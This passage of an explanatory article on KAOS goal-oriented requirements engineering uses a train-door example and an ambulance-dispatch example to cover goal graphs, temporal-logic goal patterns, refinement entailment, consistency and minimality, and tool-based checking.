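# Goal Refinement and Obstacle Analysis in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering

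## What is a goal in requirements engineering, and what does KAOS do with it?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that determines what a system must do and why anyone wants it. The system includes the planned software and the people, devices and existing programs around it. Axel van Lamsweerde's 2000 survey, *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, traces the field to a 1977 paper by Ross and Schoman, who wanted a definition of requirements to state why an organisation needs a system, which features will serve that need, and how to build the system. For about ten years most research focused on the features. Engineers gained notations for data, operations and events, but they could not use them to record the reason for a requirement, and they had no way to check whether the requirements were enough.

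The same survey reports that, of some 8,000 projects at 350 US companies, a third were never completed and half succeeded only in part. When asked about the causes, executives named poor requirements in about half of their answers. These answers are opinions rather than measurements, but they help explain why researchers began to write down and analyse the reasons for a system.

Goal-oriented requirements engineering puts goals into the model alongside everything else. KAOS, its most formal branch, comes from the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium.

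### The vocabulary, on one train

In KAOS a goal is a statement of what the whole system should bring about or preserve. Van Lamsweerde's first example in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* is that a train's doors stay closed while it moves. An agent is any active component that can take responsibility for a goal, whether a person, a device or a program. "Active" means that the component has some choice in how it behaves. An agent is a role, such as the train's driver, rather than a particular individual.

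No single agent can secure the door goal. The train controller, which is software, has no view of the wheels. It reads a measured speed and sets a door state, and it depends on a sensor for the first and on an actuator to carry out the second. Spelled out, the example comes to five statements:

| Statement | Kind | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the train is moving, its doors are closed | Goal | The system as a whole |
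| The train is moving exactly when its physical speed is not zero | Domain property | Nobody |
| When the physical speed is not zero, the measured speed is not zero | Expectation | Speed sensor |
| When the measured speed is not zero, the door state is "closed" | Requirement | Train controller |
| When the door state is "closed", the doors are physically closed | Expectation | Door actuator |

A requirement is a goal for which one agent in the planned software is responsible. An expectation is a goal for which one agent in the environment is responsible, and the software cannot enforce it. Older papers call it an assumption. Van Lamsweerde uses that term in his 2001 tutorial, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, and writes that assumptions will "hopefully" hold thanks to regulations, organisational norms or physical laws. A domain property is a statement about the world that holds whatever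 the software does. The set of all domain properties is called Dom.

Only the domain property in the table is descriptive, meaning that it states how things are. The other four are prescriptive: they state how someone wants things to be, so people can negotiate them. The railway might weaken the door goal so that staff can open the doors at walking pace in a depot, or it might pay for a second speed sensor and spread the expectation over two devices. The link between moving and having a speed is not negotiable. If a domain property turns out to be false, the engineer has made a mistake about the world and has to correct it. An analyst who files a wish under Dom therefore removes it from negotiation without anyone having agreed to it.

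This view owes a good deal to Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. Zave sums up their 1997 paper by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". Requirements concern what happens to trains, doors and passengers, and what happens at the points where the software interacts with them.

The line is less clear in practice than in the definition. *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005), an outside study of the language, distinguishes two sorts of domain property in KAOS. Some are naturally true of the objects concerned, like the one about speed. Others are hypotheses that the analyst assumes and relies on. A hypothesis about how passengers behave on a crowded platform is not open to negotiation either, but it is much easier to get wrong.

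### The goal graph

Asking HOW about the door goal leads down to the sensor, the controller and the actuator. Asking WHY the doors stay closed leads up to the goal of transporting passengers safely, which has other subgoals too, such as keeping trains within the speed limit and preventing collisions. Each answer adds a link to a graph whose form comes from artificial intelligence research on problem-solving. An AND-refinement links a goal to subgoals that together suffice for it, and KAOS defines "suffice" with exact logical conditions. An OR-refinement is a choice among several AND-refinements of the same goal.

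For the train, an alternative would be a guard who locks the doors before departure and unlocks them at the platform. The parent goal stays the same, but a requirement on software becomes an expectation about a person. Such choices determine how much of the system to automate, and van Lamsweerde reports from his industrial projects that this is the right level at which to involve decision-makers.

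Refinement stops when each subgoal can be assigned to a single agent, which roughly means that the agent can observe and control the quantities in the subgoal. WHY questions lead toward higher-level goals, and they stop when a goal would need the help of agents outside the system. For example, a railway may be built to revive the regional economy, but the train, its crew and its passengers cannot achieve that by themselves.

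Analysts don't have to start at the top of the goal graph. They can get a first set of goals by searching interview transcripts for words that express intention, or by listing the problems with the present system and negating each one. Goals high in the graph tend to outlast the requirements below them, so one graph can often represent both the present system and the planned one, which share the upper goals and have different branches underneath.

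### The satisfaction argument

The graph is there to support an argument. Write R for the requirements, E for the expectations and G for the goal:

R, E, Dom ⊨ G

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that every behaviour that satisfies the statements on the left also satisfies the goal on the right. Suppose the train in the example is moving. The domain property implies that its physical speed is not zero, and the sensor's expectation implies that the measured speed is not zero either. The controller must then keep the door state at "closed" to satisfy the requirement, and the actuator's expectation implies that the doors themselves are closed.

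Without the expectation assigned to the sensor, the argument fails at its second step. If the sensor were stuck at zero, the controller could open the doors of a moving train and still fully meet its requirement. Correct software is therefore not enough to achieve the goal, and the argument shows which other agents the goal depends on. KAOS calls a problem like the stuck sensor an obstacle.

Arguments of this form chain together. In van Lamsweerde's 2008 retrospective, *Requirements Engineering*, the chain runs from the requirements and expectations at the bottom, through each parent goal, up to the high-level goal of interest. An engineer can follow it down from a business objective to a technical detail, or up from the detail to the reason for it.

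The satisfaction argument also gives "complete" and "pertinent" precise meanings. A set of requirements is complete if, together with the expectations and Dom, it entails every identified goal. A requirement is pertinent if the satisfaction argument for at least one identified goal uses it.

Completeness in this sense is relative to the goals on the list and to the expectations and domain properties that the analysts know of. The criterion can expose a missing requirement for a known goal, but not a missing goal. If the door goal is the only goal, the controller's one requirement is complete, even though a train whose doors never open satisfies it. Adding the goal that passengers can get on and off at platforms makes the set of requirements incomplete. Van Lamsweerde's fuller version of the example includes goals for safe entry and exit and for sparing passengers delay, each of which puts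 its own condition on when the doors open.

Pertinence works in the opposite direction, by identifying requirements that may be unnecessary. Suppose the controller is required to sound a chime before the doors close. Neither argument uses this requirement, so the analyst should either delete it or ask WHY it is there, which might reveal an unwritten goal such as warning passengers who are still boarding. The test doesn't determine which of the two to do.

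Users of the method can partly decide how strict the argument has to be. In his 2001 tutorial, van Lamsweerde defined completeness in terms of goals that can be proved from the specification; in his 2008 retrospective, he wrote of goals that can be argued to be satisfied. The looser wording fits a method in which formal logic is optional and most statements may stay in ordinary language. An informal argument can hide a gap that a proof would reveal, but it still forces the analyst to write the expectations down, which is a large part of the work in the train example.

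### The four models and where they came from

According to Matulevičius and Heymans, a KAOS description of a system has four main parts. The goal model is the AND/OR graph. The object model defines the things that the goals mention, such as trains, blocks of track, and the relation of a train being on a block. The agent model records which agent is responsible for which goal and what each agent can monitor or control. The operation model describes the services that agents perform, such as opening the doors, and the conditions under which they may or must perform them. Later accounts from Louvain add models of behaviour and risk.

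The idea that explicit goals provide a completeness criterion is older than KAOS. Van Lamsweerde writes that Yue was "probably the first" to argue for it, in 1987. In the same year, Feather published a formal framework in which agents restrict their own behaviour to meet the constraints they are responsible for. KAOS combined the two ideas. In *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (1991), Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde proposed using goals to drive the building of the model, and pointed out that goals and agents usually disappear from the final formal specification. Later work usually cites their 1993 paper, *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*, for the method.

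KAOS first stood for "Knowledge Acquisition in Automated Specification" and later for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", which roughly reflects how its emphasis shifted. The Louvain group went on to add provably correct refinement patterns, an analysis of conflicts between goals, techniques for handling obstacles, and a way to derive operations from goals.

### Soft goals and the qualitative alternative

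The satisfaction argument does not apply to soft goals, whose satisfaction nobody can establish in a clear-cut way. "Boarding should be easy for passengers" is a soft goal because one design may make boarding easier than another, but no behaviour of the train simply satisfies it. "Non-functional" goals, which concern qualities such as security or speed, are not always soft. Keeping sensitive information secret is traditionally classed as non-functional, yet one can always determine whether a disclosure has happened, so it is a yes-or-no goal. KAOS uses yes-or-no goals to derive operations, and soft goals to choose between the alternatives in an OR-refinement. Matulevičius and Heymans found that soft goals were a late addition to KAOS, and that the definitions left open whether a soft goal could be a requirement or an expectation.

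Two related approaches put soft goals at the centre. The NFR framework (for non-functional requirements), from John Mylopoulos's group, appeared in the early 1990s independently of KAOS, and i* grew out of the same circle. Where KAOS asks whether subgoals entail their parent, these approaches ask how far one element supports or harms another, and they settle for "satisficing", meaning good enough. In the current standard version of i*, which Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, define, a link to a quality has one of four labels: Make and Help for sufficient and weak evidence in favour, Break and Hurt for sufficient and weak evidence against. The subject matter differs as well. Yu, in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering*, the 1997 paper that presents i*, objects that KAOS and similar methods take a global view of goals,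 which engineers then reduce from the top down to actions. His own models show actors with separate interests who depend on one another and are exposed when a partner lets them down. The top-down charge is one that van Lamsweerde rejects as a common misunderstanding, and the WHY questions bear him out. Yu's other point seems to me_

 the stronger one: a satisfaction argument shows that a goal follows if every agent does its part, and leaves aside whether each agent has any interest in doing so.

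Qualitative labels are easy to apply, and they work where nobody can state a goal formally, but they lose information quickly. In *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, van Lamsweerde tries them on a meeting scheduler that needs people's availability. It can email them, read their electronic agendas, or assume default working days. Email is slow but accurate, and the agendas are quick but often wrong. After the labels are propagated up the graph, both email and agendas are rated "undetermined".

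His remedy is to give each soft goal a measurable criterion, such as at most four interactions per participant, and then score the options against the weighted goals. With accuracy weighted at 0.5, speed at 0.3 and two lesser soft goals at 0.1 each, email scores 0.73, the agendas 0.55 and the defaults 0.46. Swapping the weights of accuracy and speed puts the agendas ahead of email, 0.67 to 0.65. The weights are still a judgement about what matters to the system's users, even if the scores are based on measurements.

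## How is a goal stated precisely enough to be checked?

A yes-or-no goal needs no weights, but analysts must agree on which behaviours satisfy it. The door goal, for example, doesn't make clear whether the doors may open at the very moment the train stops. In KAOS, analysts settle such questions by writing the goal in linear temporal logic, a small formal language for describing how things change over time.

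### Behaviours and operators

A state gives the value of every variable in the system at one moment, such as a measured speed of 40 and a door state of "closed". A behaviour is an endless sequence of states, one for each tick of a clock, and the analyst can make the tick as short as the problem needs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a system that stops by repeating its last state forever.

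A goal defines a set of admissible behaviours. The system satisfies the goal if every behaviour it can produce belongs to that set, so a single behaviour outside the set violates the goal.

A formula is true or false at a particular position in a behaviour. The table lists the main operators from van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*.

| Operator | Plain reading | Holds at position i when |
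|---|---|---|
| ○P | next | P holds at the next position |
| ◊P | eventually | P holds at i or at some later position |
| ❑P | always | P holds at i and at every later position |
| P U Q | P until Q | Q holds at some position j, now or later, and P holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j |
| P W Q | P unless Q | P U Q holds, or ❑P holds |
| •P | previous | P holds at the previous position |
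| ♦P | once | P holds at some time in the past |
| ■P | always so far | P holds at all times in the past |

The future includes the present here, so ◊P holds if P is true now. @P means that P has just become true, so it holds now but did not hold at the previous tick.

Most goals are conditional, but ordinary implication is too weak to state them. P → Q fails only when P is true and Q is false, and on its own it applies only to the first position. "If the measured speed is not zero, the door state is 'closed'" would then constrain the train controller only at that position, when the train is probably stationary. KAOS therefore uses strong implication, P ⇒ Q, which means ❑(P → Q) and requires P → Q to hold at every position.

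People often forget "always" when they write temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave exercises to several classes of students and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the last three of the four rounds, a missing (or occasionally superfluous) "always" was the most common error when participants translated English sentences into formulas, with 64 cases in 398 answers. Strong implication supplies the outermost "always", but the analyst still has to write any that belong further inside the formula. For example, "once the alarm has sounded, the doors stay unlocked for good" requires P ⇒ ❑Q, but the analyst may well write P ⇒ Q.

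### The four categories

KAOS sorts goals by the shape of their formulas. In the formulas, C stands for a current condition, T for a target condition and N for a new condition.

| Category | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T | A borrower who requests a book eventually gets a copy |
| Cease | C ⇒ ◊¬T | After the last person leaves a room, the light eventually goes off |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | While the measured speed is not zero, the door state is "closed" |
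| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | While one train is on a block of track, no other train is on it |

The four goal patterns have only two logical forms, because Cease is Achieve with a negated target and Avoid is Maintain with a negated target. The four names are for the people who write and read the model, and Van Lamsweerde remarks that they let non-experts "use elementary temporal logic without knowing it".

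Of the two Maintain formulas, C ⇒ T requires T only while C holds, so the doors must stay closed as long as the speed is not zero. When C is a momentary event, such as the first person entering a room, T has to outlast it, so the analyst needs C ⇒ T W N, where N specifies what may end the obligation.

The boundary between the categories is a little blurred in practice. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, a mine's pump controller must have the pump switch on at the tick after the high-water signal comes on. They name this goal Maintain but apply a pattern called "Immediate Achieve" to it. The goal includes a one-tick delay because a controller cannot detect a signal and respond to it in the same state.

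Most real goals also have a deadline. To express one, van Lamsweerde and Letier define the distance between two positions as the number of ticks between them multiplied by the length u of a tick:

dist(i, j) = |j − i| × u

The bounded formula ◊≤d P holds at position i when P holds at some position j ≥ i with dist(i, j) ≤ d. If each tick lasts one second, ◊≤3m P means that P holds now or at one of the next 180 ticks. Replacing ◊ with ◊≤d adds a deadline to an Achieve or Cease goal.

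### The ambulance goal, symbol by symbol

The main example in van Lamsweerde and Letier is the dispatching of ambulances in London, where a real system had failed publicly. One of its goals is that, for every call about an incident that the service has responded to, an ambulance within 11 minutes of the scene is mobilized within 3 minutes. They call it Achieve[AmbulanceMobilization]. With their variable names written out in full, the formula is:

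```
∀ call: Call, incident: Incident
  Responded(call) ∧ About(call, incident)
  ⇒ ◊≤3m ∃ ambulance: Ambulance
        Mobilized(ambulance, incident)
        ∧ •[Available(ambulance)
            ∧ TimeDist(ambulance.Loc, incident.Loc) ≤ 11]
```

In the first line, ∀ means "for all", so the rest applies to every call and every incident. The second line gives the condition C, which holds when the service has responded to the call and (∧) the call is about this incident. The strong implication ⇒ requires that whenever C holds, what follows also holds. ◊≤3m means that the rest must hold at some point within three minutes of that tick, and ∃ means that at least one ambulance must meet the remaining conditions.

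The specification elsewhere defines Mobilized(ambulance, incident) to mean that the ambulance has a crew and its destination is the location of the incident. The part in square brackets refers to the tick just before mobilization, when the ambulance must have been available and at most 11 minutes from the scene. The • is needed because an ambulance presumably stops being available once it is mobilized, so the two conditions could not both be true at the same tick.

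Take a service with one ambulance and a single call, and let each tick last a minute.

| Minute | Nearby ambulance | Distant ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Service responds to the call; ambulance available, 9 minutes away | Service responds to the call; ambulance available, 14 minutes away |
| 1 | Available, 8 minutes away | Available, 14 minutes away |
| 2 | Mobilized | Mobilized |
| 3 | Mobilized | Mobilized |

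C holds only at minute 0, so some minute from 0 to 3 must satisfy the rest of the formula. With the nearby ambulance, minute 2 does, because the ambulance is mobilized then and was available and 8 minutes away one minute earlier. C is false at every minute except 0, so the implication holds trivially at those minutes and this timeline satisfies the goal.

The distant ambulance is mobilized just as quickly, but the look back at minute 2 shows it 14 minutes away, and the look back at minute 3 shows it no longer available. The three minutes are then over, so nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

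The formula also shows details that are unclear or different in the English. The paper's informal definition gives the mobilization time as less than three minutes, while the formula also allows exactly three. Under the formula, an ambulance is mobilized once it has a crew and a destination, even if it has not moved. Other goals in the graph have to ensure that it arrives.

Repeat calls are harder to handle. Suppose a second witness reports the same crash five minutes after the ambulance was mobilized. The formula covers every call, so it requires an ambulance to change from available to mobilized within three minutes of the response to the second call. The ambulance already on its way does not qualify, so the goal, read literally, requires another one. A similar problem arises if Responded stays true after the service has dealt with a call, because C then holds again at every tick. Writing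 @Responded(call) would fix this second problem, but the people who run the service would still have to decide what should happen on a repeat call.

### When a formula holds for the wrong reason

If the service never responds to any call, C is never true and the ambulance goal still holds at every tick. Logicians call such a goal vacuously true. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the standard example of a property that requires an acknowledgment after every request, which may hold only because nobody ever sends a request. Model checkers search a model for behaviours that violate a formula, and most report only success in such cases. Vacuity detection is an additional check that catches them.

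Vacuous truth is harmless on a night without incidents, but it is a problem when the condition C depends on an agent inside the system, as Responded does, because that agent can then satisfy the goal by doing less. Adding another goal, that the service responds to every call within a set number of seconds, fixes this.

An "eventually" without a deadline causes a different difficulty, because no finite record can show that the goal has been violated. Even if a borrower has waited ten years for a book, a copy might become available tomorrow. The library's goal is violated only if the wait never ends, as in a behaviour Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe, where another borrower always takes each copy as soon as it is returned. An analyst can find this endless cycle in a model of the library, but not in the loan register.

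*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* makes the same point about responsibility. An agent can put off an unbounded goal indefinitely without violating it at any identifiable moment, so KAOS does not assign such goals to single agents. "Until" has the same weakness, because it also requires an event to happen at some unspecified time.

"Unless" does not require its second condition to happen at all. Letier and van Lamsweerde's example is a room light that comes on when the first person enters and stays on unless the last person leaves:

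FirstEntry ⇒ ○(LightOn W (LastExit ∧ LightOn))

A light that never goes off satisfies this goal, even after everyone has left. LastExit only ends the obligation to keep the light on, so a separate Cease goal is needed to require switching it off. The second LightOn is needed because T need not hold at the tick when N becomes true. Without it, the light could go out while the last person was still leaving.

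Greenman and colleagues found that many people miss the difference between the operators "until" and "unless". When translating formulas into English, half of a class of 57 students and 9 of the 11 students in a later round overlooked that "until" guarantees that its second condition eventually holds. They read it as the weaker "unless", which may therefore be the more natural reading and is the one KAOS uses in Maintain goals. The English word "until" can still mislead an analyst, because someone who asks for a light to stay on "until the last person leaves" probably expects it to go off afterwards, and neither operator requires that.

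### Safety, liveness and why KAOS avoids the words

Computer scientists usually divide such properties into safety properties, under which something bad never happens, and liveness properties, under which something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider defined a safety property as one where every behaviour that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. They defined a liveness property as one where every finite beginning can continue into a behaviour that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "P until Q" combines "P does not fail before Q" with "Q eventually happens".

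Maintain and Avoid goals are normally safety properties, since a violation can be detected at the tick when it occurs. Achieve and Cease goals are normally liveness properties if they have no deadline, but adding a deadline makes them safety properties. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and traced this to the fact that time always moves on. In the example of the distant ambulance, once minute 3 has passed, the finite record settles whether the goal was met. Achieve[AmbulanceMobilization] is therefore a safety property in the technical sense, even though it is an Achieve goal.

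KAOS avoids the words "safety" and "liveness" because it already uses "safety goal" in the everyday sense of a goal about preventing harm, and a property can easily fit one sense of "safety" without fitting the other. Keeping a journal's reviewers anonymous is a safety property in the logician's sense, but in KAOS it is a security goal. A requirement that an alarm eventually sound when methane in a mine reaches a critical level serves safety in the everyday sense, but without a deadline it is a liveness property.

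### How much of the logic an analyst has to write

Every KAOS goal has an outer layer that contains its name, its category, its links in the graph and a plain-language definition. The formula belongs to an inner layer, which is optional. Van Lamsweerde describes the method as having two buttons. The analyst works with diagrams and text by default, and presses the formal button only for the parts of a model that are critical enough to justify it.

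The results in Greenman and colleagues support this economy. In two rounds with students, 47% of the formulas that participants wrote from English were wrong, as were 28% of the researchers' formulas. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. The participants had no tools for testing their formulas, so practising analysts might do better. Still, reading was clearly easier than writing, which suggests having a few specialists write the formulas and others check them against the definition in ordinary language.

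That check is still necessary when a language model drafts the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a valid formula may not match the intended requirement, and that people without training in formal methods have trouble telling whether it does.

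## When do subgoals really add up to the parent goal?

Once an analyst has written a goal and its subgoals as formulas, logic can settle whether the subgoals suffice. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, gave KAOS its formal account of refinement. The subgoals G1, …, Gn correctly AND-refine a goal G if they meet three conditions:

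| Condition | Formula | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G | A missing subgoal |
| Consistency | {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false | Subgoals that no behaviour can satisfy together |
| Minimality | For each i, Dom and the subgoals other than Gi ⊭ G | A subgoal that the others make unnecessary |

The sign ⊭ means "does not entail", and "false" is a statement that no behaviour satisfies. KAOS papers usually call the first condition "completeness", which is easy to confuse with the completeness of a whole set of requirements.

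Consistency has to be a separate condition because contradictory subgoals pass the entailment test. No behaviour satisfies all of them, so none can satisfy them while violating G. They therefore entail G, and for the same reason they also entail its negation. A team that tested only entailment could approve subgoals that no system can satisfy.

Some goal notations avoid this effect. *Multi-Object Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (2016) describes an earlier qualitative approach that gives each goal four separate propositions, for full and partial evidence that it is satisfied or denied. A goal can then have full evidence of both satisfaction and denial without every other proposition becoming true. But such a model can't treat a conflict as an inconsistency.

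In an OR-refinement, each alternative must be a correct AND-refinement of G by itself, because the organisation will build only one of them. Analysts can easily mistake a division into cases for a set of alternatives. In van Lamsweerde's library example, a borrower gets a copy if one is available, and otherwise a copy becomes available soon. One library has to handle both cases, so they form an AND-refinement. If an analyst drew them as alternatives, the resulting library could end up serving borrowers only when a copy is available. A physical library and an electronic one, by contrast, are true alternatives.

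*SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) presents a stricter variant, which models each goal as an event with a starting condition and a result. In this variant, the result of either alternative must also prevent the other from starting.

### The door goal, proved

The train-door example has one domain property and three subgoals:

```
G     Moving ⇒ DoorsClosed
Dom   Moving ⇔ speed ≠ 0
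E1    speed ≠ 0 ⇒ measuredSpeed ≠ 0              (speed sensor)
R     measuredSpeed ≠ 0 ⇒ doorState = 'closed'   (train controller)
E2    doorState = 'closed' ⇒ DoorsClosed         (door actuator)
```

The sign ⇔ means strong implication in both directions. To prove the entailment, take any behaviour that satisfies Dom, E1, R and E2, and any position i in it.

1. If Moving is false at i, then Moving → DoorsClosed holds there trivially.
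2. If Moving is true at i, Dom implies that speed ≠ 0 at i.
3. E1 then implies that measuredSpeed ≠ 0 at i.
4. R implies that doorState = 'closed' at i.
5. E2 implies that DoorsClosed is true at i.

Moving → DoorsClosed therefore holds at i, and since i could be any position, G holds.

The proof uses only one direction of each link. A sensor stuck at 40 satisfies E1, but the controller then never opens the doors. The goal of letting passengers off therefore needs the converse expectation, that the measured speed is zero when the train has stopped.

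E2 requires the doors to be physically closed at the very tick when the door state is "closed", but real doors take a few seconds to close. If E2 allowed them two seconds, a train could pull away with its doors still closing, and G would fail although every agent had met its subgoal. The railway would then need another subgoal, such as the train not starting until the doors have closed.

### Taking subgoals away and adding them

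The entailment fails if we drop E1, R or E2. Each row of this table describes a state that, repeated forever, violates G and one of these three but satisfies everything else. The first row covers E1, and the others cover R and E2.

| Subgoal removed | Speed | Measured speed | Door state | Doors | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 40 | 0 | open | open | Sensor stuck at zero |
| R | 40 | 40 | open | open | Controller ignores the reading |
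| E2 | 40 | 40 | closed | open | Doors jammed |

In the first row, Dom holds because the train is moving and its speed is not zero. R holds because it requires nothing when the measured speed is zero, and E2 holds because it requires nothing when the door state is "open". But the train is moving with its doors open, so G is false. A behaviour that satisfies the premises but violates the conclusion, as this one does, is called a countermodel, and a single countermodel refutes an entailment.

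The three countermodels prove that the original refinement is minimal, since each removal leaves a set that no longer entails G. The refinement is also consistent, because a train that runs forever with correct readings and closed doors satisfies all of it.

Suppose the railway adds a second speed sensor, and the controller closes the doors if either reading is nonzero. If each sensor has its own expectation, the refinement is no longer minimal, because the analyst could drop either expectation, though not both. But the engineers want the second sensor because the first may fail. The design relies only on at least one reading being nonzero whenever the speed is nonzero, so the formulas should state that. This weaker subgoal makes the refinement minimal again, and it still holds when one sensor fails. A failed minimality check is therefore a reason to re-examine the subgoals, which may need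 rewriting rather than deleting.

A contradictory subgoal does more damage. Suppose the maintenance staff want to test the doors at least once on a rolling train:

◊(measuredSpeed ≠ 0 ∧ doorState = 'open')

R forbids this, so no behaviour satisfies the enlarged set. The set still entails that the doors stay closed while the train moves, but it also entails that they open at full speed.

The consistency condition catches only outright contradictions. Suppose the new subgoal is instead that the door state is "open" whenever the train is at a platform. A train moving at a platform would then need its door state to be "open" and "closed" at once. The set still passes, because a train that never leaves its siding satisfies every subgoal. KAOS uses the term "divergence" for a clash that arises only under some feasible condition. The analyst can find this one by adding the condition to the check,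 which then fails because no behaviour that includes a moving train at a platform satisfies all the subgoals.

### How tools check a refinement

All three conditions reduce to questions about whether some behaviour satisfies a formula. Entailment holds exactly when no behaviour satisfies

G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

To check consistency, the tool searches for a behaviour that satisfies G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ Dom. To check minimality, it leaves out one subgoal at a time and searches for a countermodel.

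The door goal is small enough to check by hand, with only five yes-or-no facts: whether the train is moving, whether its speed is zero, whether the measured speed is zero, whether the door state is "closed", and whether the doors are closed. Of the 32 combinations, five satisfy the premises, and none of the five has a moving train with open doors. Without E1, eight combinations satisfy the premises, and one of them is the stuck-sensor case. Checking single states is enough here because no formula relates one tick to another. A goal with "eventually" requires a search through sequences of states.

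Theorem provers can handle such goals without limiting the number of trains or the length of a behaviour. The Louvain group used STeP, the Stanford Temporal Prover, which Manna, Anuchitanukul and colleagues describe in *STeP* as combining model checking with deduction so that it also works for systems with infinitely many states. The user has to help with the proof, which, according to Manna's *Beyond Model Checking*, may mean supplying auxiliary invariants (facts that hold in every state) for safety properties and intermediate assertions for properties that require progress. Van Lamsweerde calls this approach heavyweight and says a failed proof gives the analyst no real clue about what is wrong. Analysts can avoid much of this work by using ready-made proofs of common refinements.

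Proof assistants have improved since then. In *LeanLTL*, Vin and Miller (2025) add temporal logic to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. In one example, they assume rules for two traffic lights and their queues, then prove that exactly one light is green at any time and each turns green infinitely often. Their proof has the same structure as a goal refinement, with the assumed rules in place of subgoals.

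Lean can also reason about numbers, which plain temporal logic cannot. Suppose a speed sensor is accurate to within 1 km/h and the controller keeps the doors closed at any reading above 5 km/h. The doors are then closed at any speed above 6 km/h, but a solver that treats "speed > 6" and "reading > 5" as unrelated propositions cannot derive this. However, the 2025 version of LeanLTL lacks operators for the past and for deadlines, and the ambulance goal needs both.

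Searching for countermodels takes less expertise. *Early Verification and Validation of Mission Critical Systems* (Ponsard, Massonet and colleagues, 2004) presents FAUST, a toolset that does this for KAOS models. The analyst picks a refinement, fixes the objects involved, such as one train and three blocks of track, and sets a maximum length for behaviours. FAUST passes the resulting formula to an existing solver and translates any countermodel back into the terms of the goal model.

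In one example, FAUST checked the goal that a train on a block eventually reaches the next block. The proposed subgoals were that the signal eventually changes to "go" and that a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. It found a countermodel in which the train goes back to the previous block instead of waiting for the signal. The analyst had left out the subgoal that the train stays where it is until it can move on. A countermodel like this points toward the missing subgoal, which a failed proof attempt rarely does.

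Ponsard and colleagues report that a check often takes seconds and rarely minutes, because each formula covers only one refinement. But the limits on objects and length mean that the search can miss countermodels. A search with one train, for example, can't find a countermodel that needs two, so finding none does not prove the entailment in general.

A tool can also find no countermodel because of how it searches. Bounded tools represent an endless behaviour as a finite sequence that loops back to an earlier state. If a subgoal requires a counter to increase forever, no such loop exists, so the tool finds no countermodel whatever the parent goal is. The consistency check also finds no behaviour in this case, which should alert the analyst.

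FAUST's minimality check, as the paper describes it, does not match the paper's own definition of minimality. The check looks for a behaviour that satisfies the parent goal but violates at least one subgoal. For example, a train's sensor could be stuck while its doors happen to be closed. That behaviour exists whether or not any subgoal is superfluous.

Current solvers offer a better test. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver called BLACK to look for conflicts among requirements that language models have translated into temporal logic. BLACK returns a behaviour that satisfies all the formulas if one exists. Otherwise it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own.

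For a refinement, the solver would take the subgoals, Dom and ¬G as input, and the core would provide information about all three conditions. If there is a core, the entailment holds. If the core omits ¬G, the subgoals and Dom are inconsistent even without it. If the core omits a subgoal, the entailment holds without that subgoal, so the refinement is not minimal.

One core may not reveal every superfluous subgoal. With two speed sensors there are two minimal cores, each containing the expectation for a different sensor. The analyst needs both cores to see that either expectation could be dropped. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) tests tools that list such cores for a temporal logic with finite behaviours. It also notes that some solvers don't guarantee that the core they return is minimal.

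Automatic tools can now handle unbounded numbers too. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (2026) compares five tools that check temporal formulas against systems with infinitely many states. The most successful, MoAT, reached a verdict in 1,222 cases and took about a second on average. nuXmv, the successor to one of FAUST's solvers, reached a verdict in 1,121. These figures indicate what the technology can do, but they don't measure its performance on goal models, because checking a system against a formula is a somewhat different task from checking whether subgoals entail a parent goal.

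### From one refinement to the whole graph

Entailments can be chained from one level of the goal graph to the next. Suppose that keeping the doors closed while the train moves, preventing collisions and respecting the speed limit together entail safe transportation. Any behaviour that satisfies Dom, E1, R and E2 satisfies the door goal, and if it also satisfies the other two goals, it satisfies safe transportation. The analyst can therefore replace the door goal with E1, R and E2 in the argument for safe transportation, and do the same on every other branch. At an OR-refinement, the analyst uses the alternative that the organisation has chosen.

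When one refinement changes, analysts usually need to recheck only that refinement. For example, if the railway replaces the sensor, the proof about safe transportation still holds as long as the new subgoals entail the door goal.

*Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems* (2017) carries this out for a molecular device that raises an alarm when a regular "heartbeat" signal stops. Its three main theorems, one for each refinement in the goal model, together verify the whole tree. The goals are probabilistic, so their error margins must be compatible across the refinements. For example, two smaller margins must add up to no more than ε, the chance of error that the top goal allows.

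Consistency does not carry over in this way from individual refinements to the whole graph. If the staff's door test belonged to a separate maintenance branch, both branches could pass all their local checks, and the requirements at the bottom of the graph would still contradict each other. Ponsard and colleagues warn that correct refinements do not ensure a consistent specification, and that conflicts cannot be checked one goal at a time. Minimal refinements do not ensure a minimal specification either, since a strong requirement in one branch can make a requirement in another unnecessary.

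### What the proof takes from Dom

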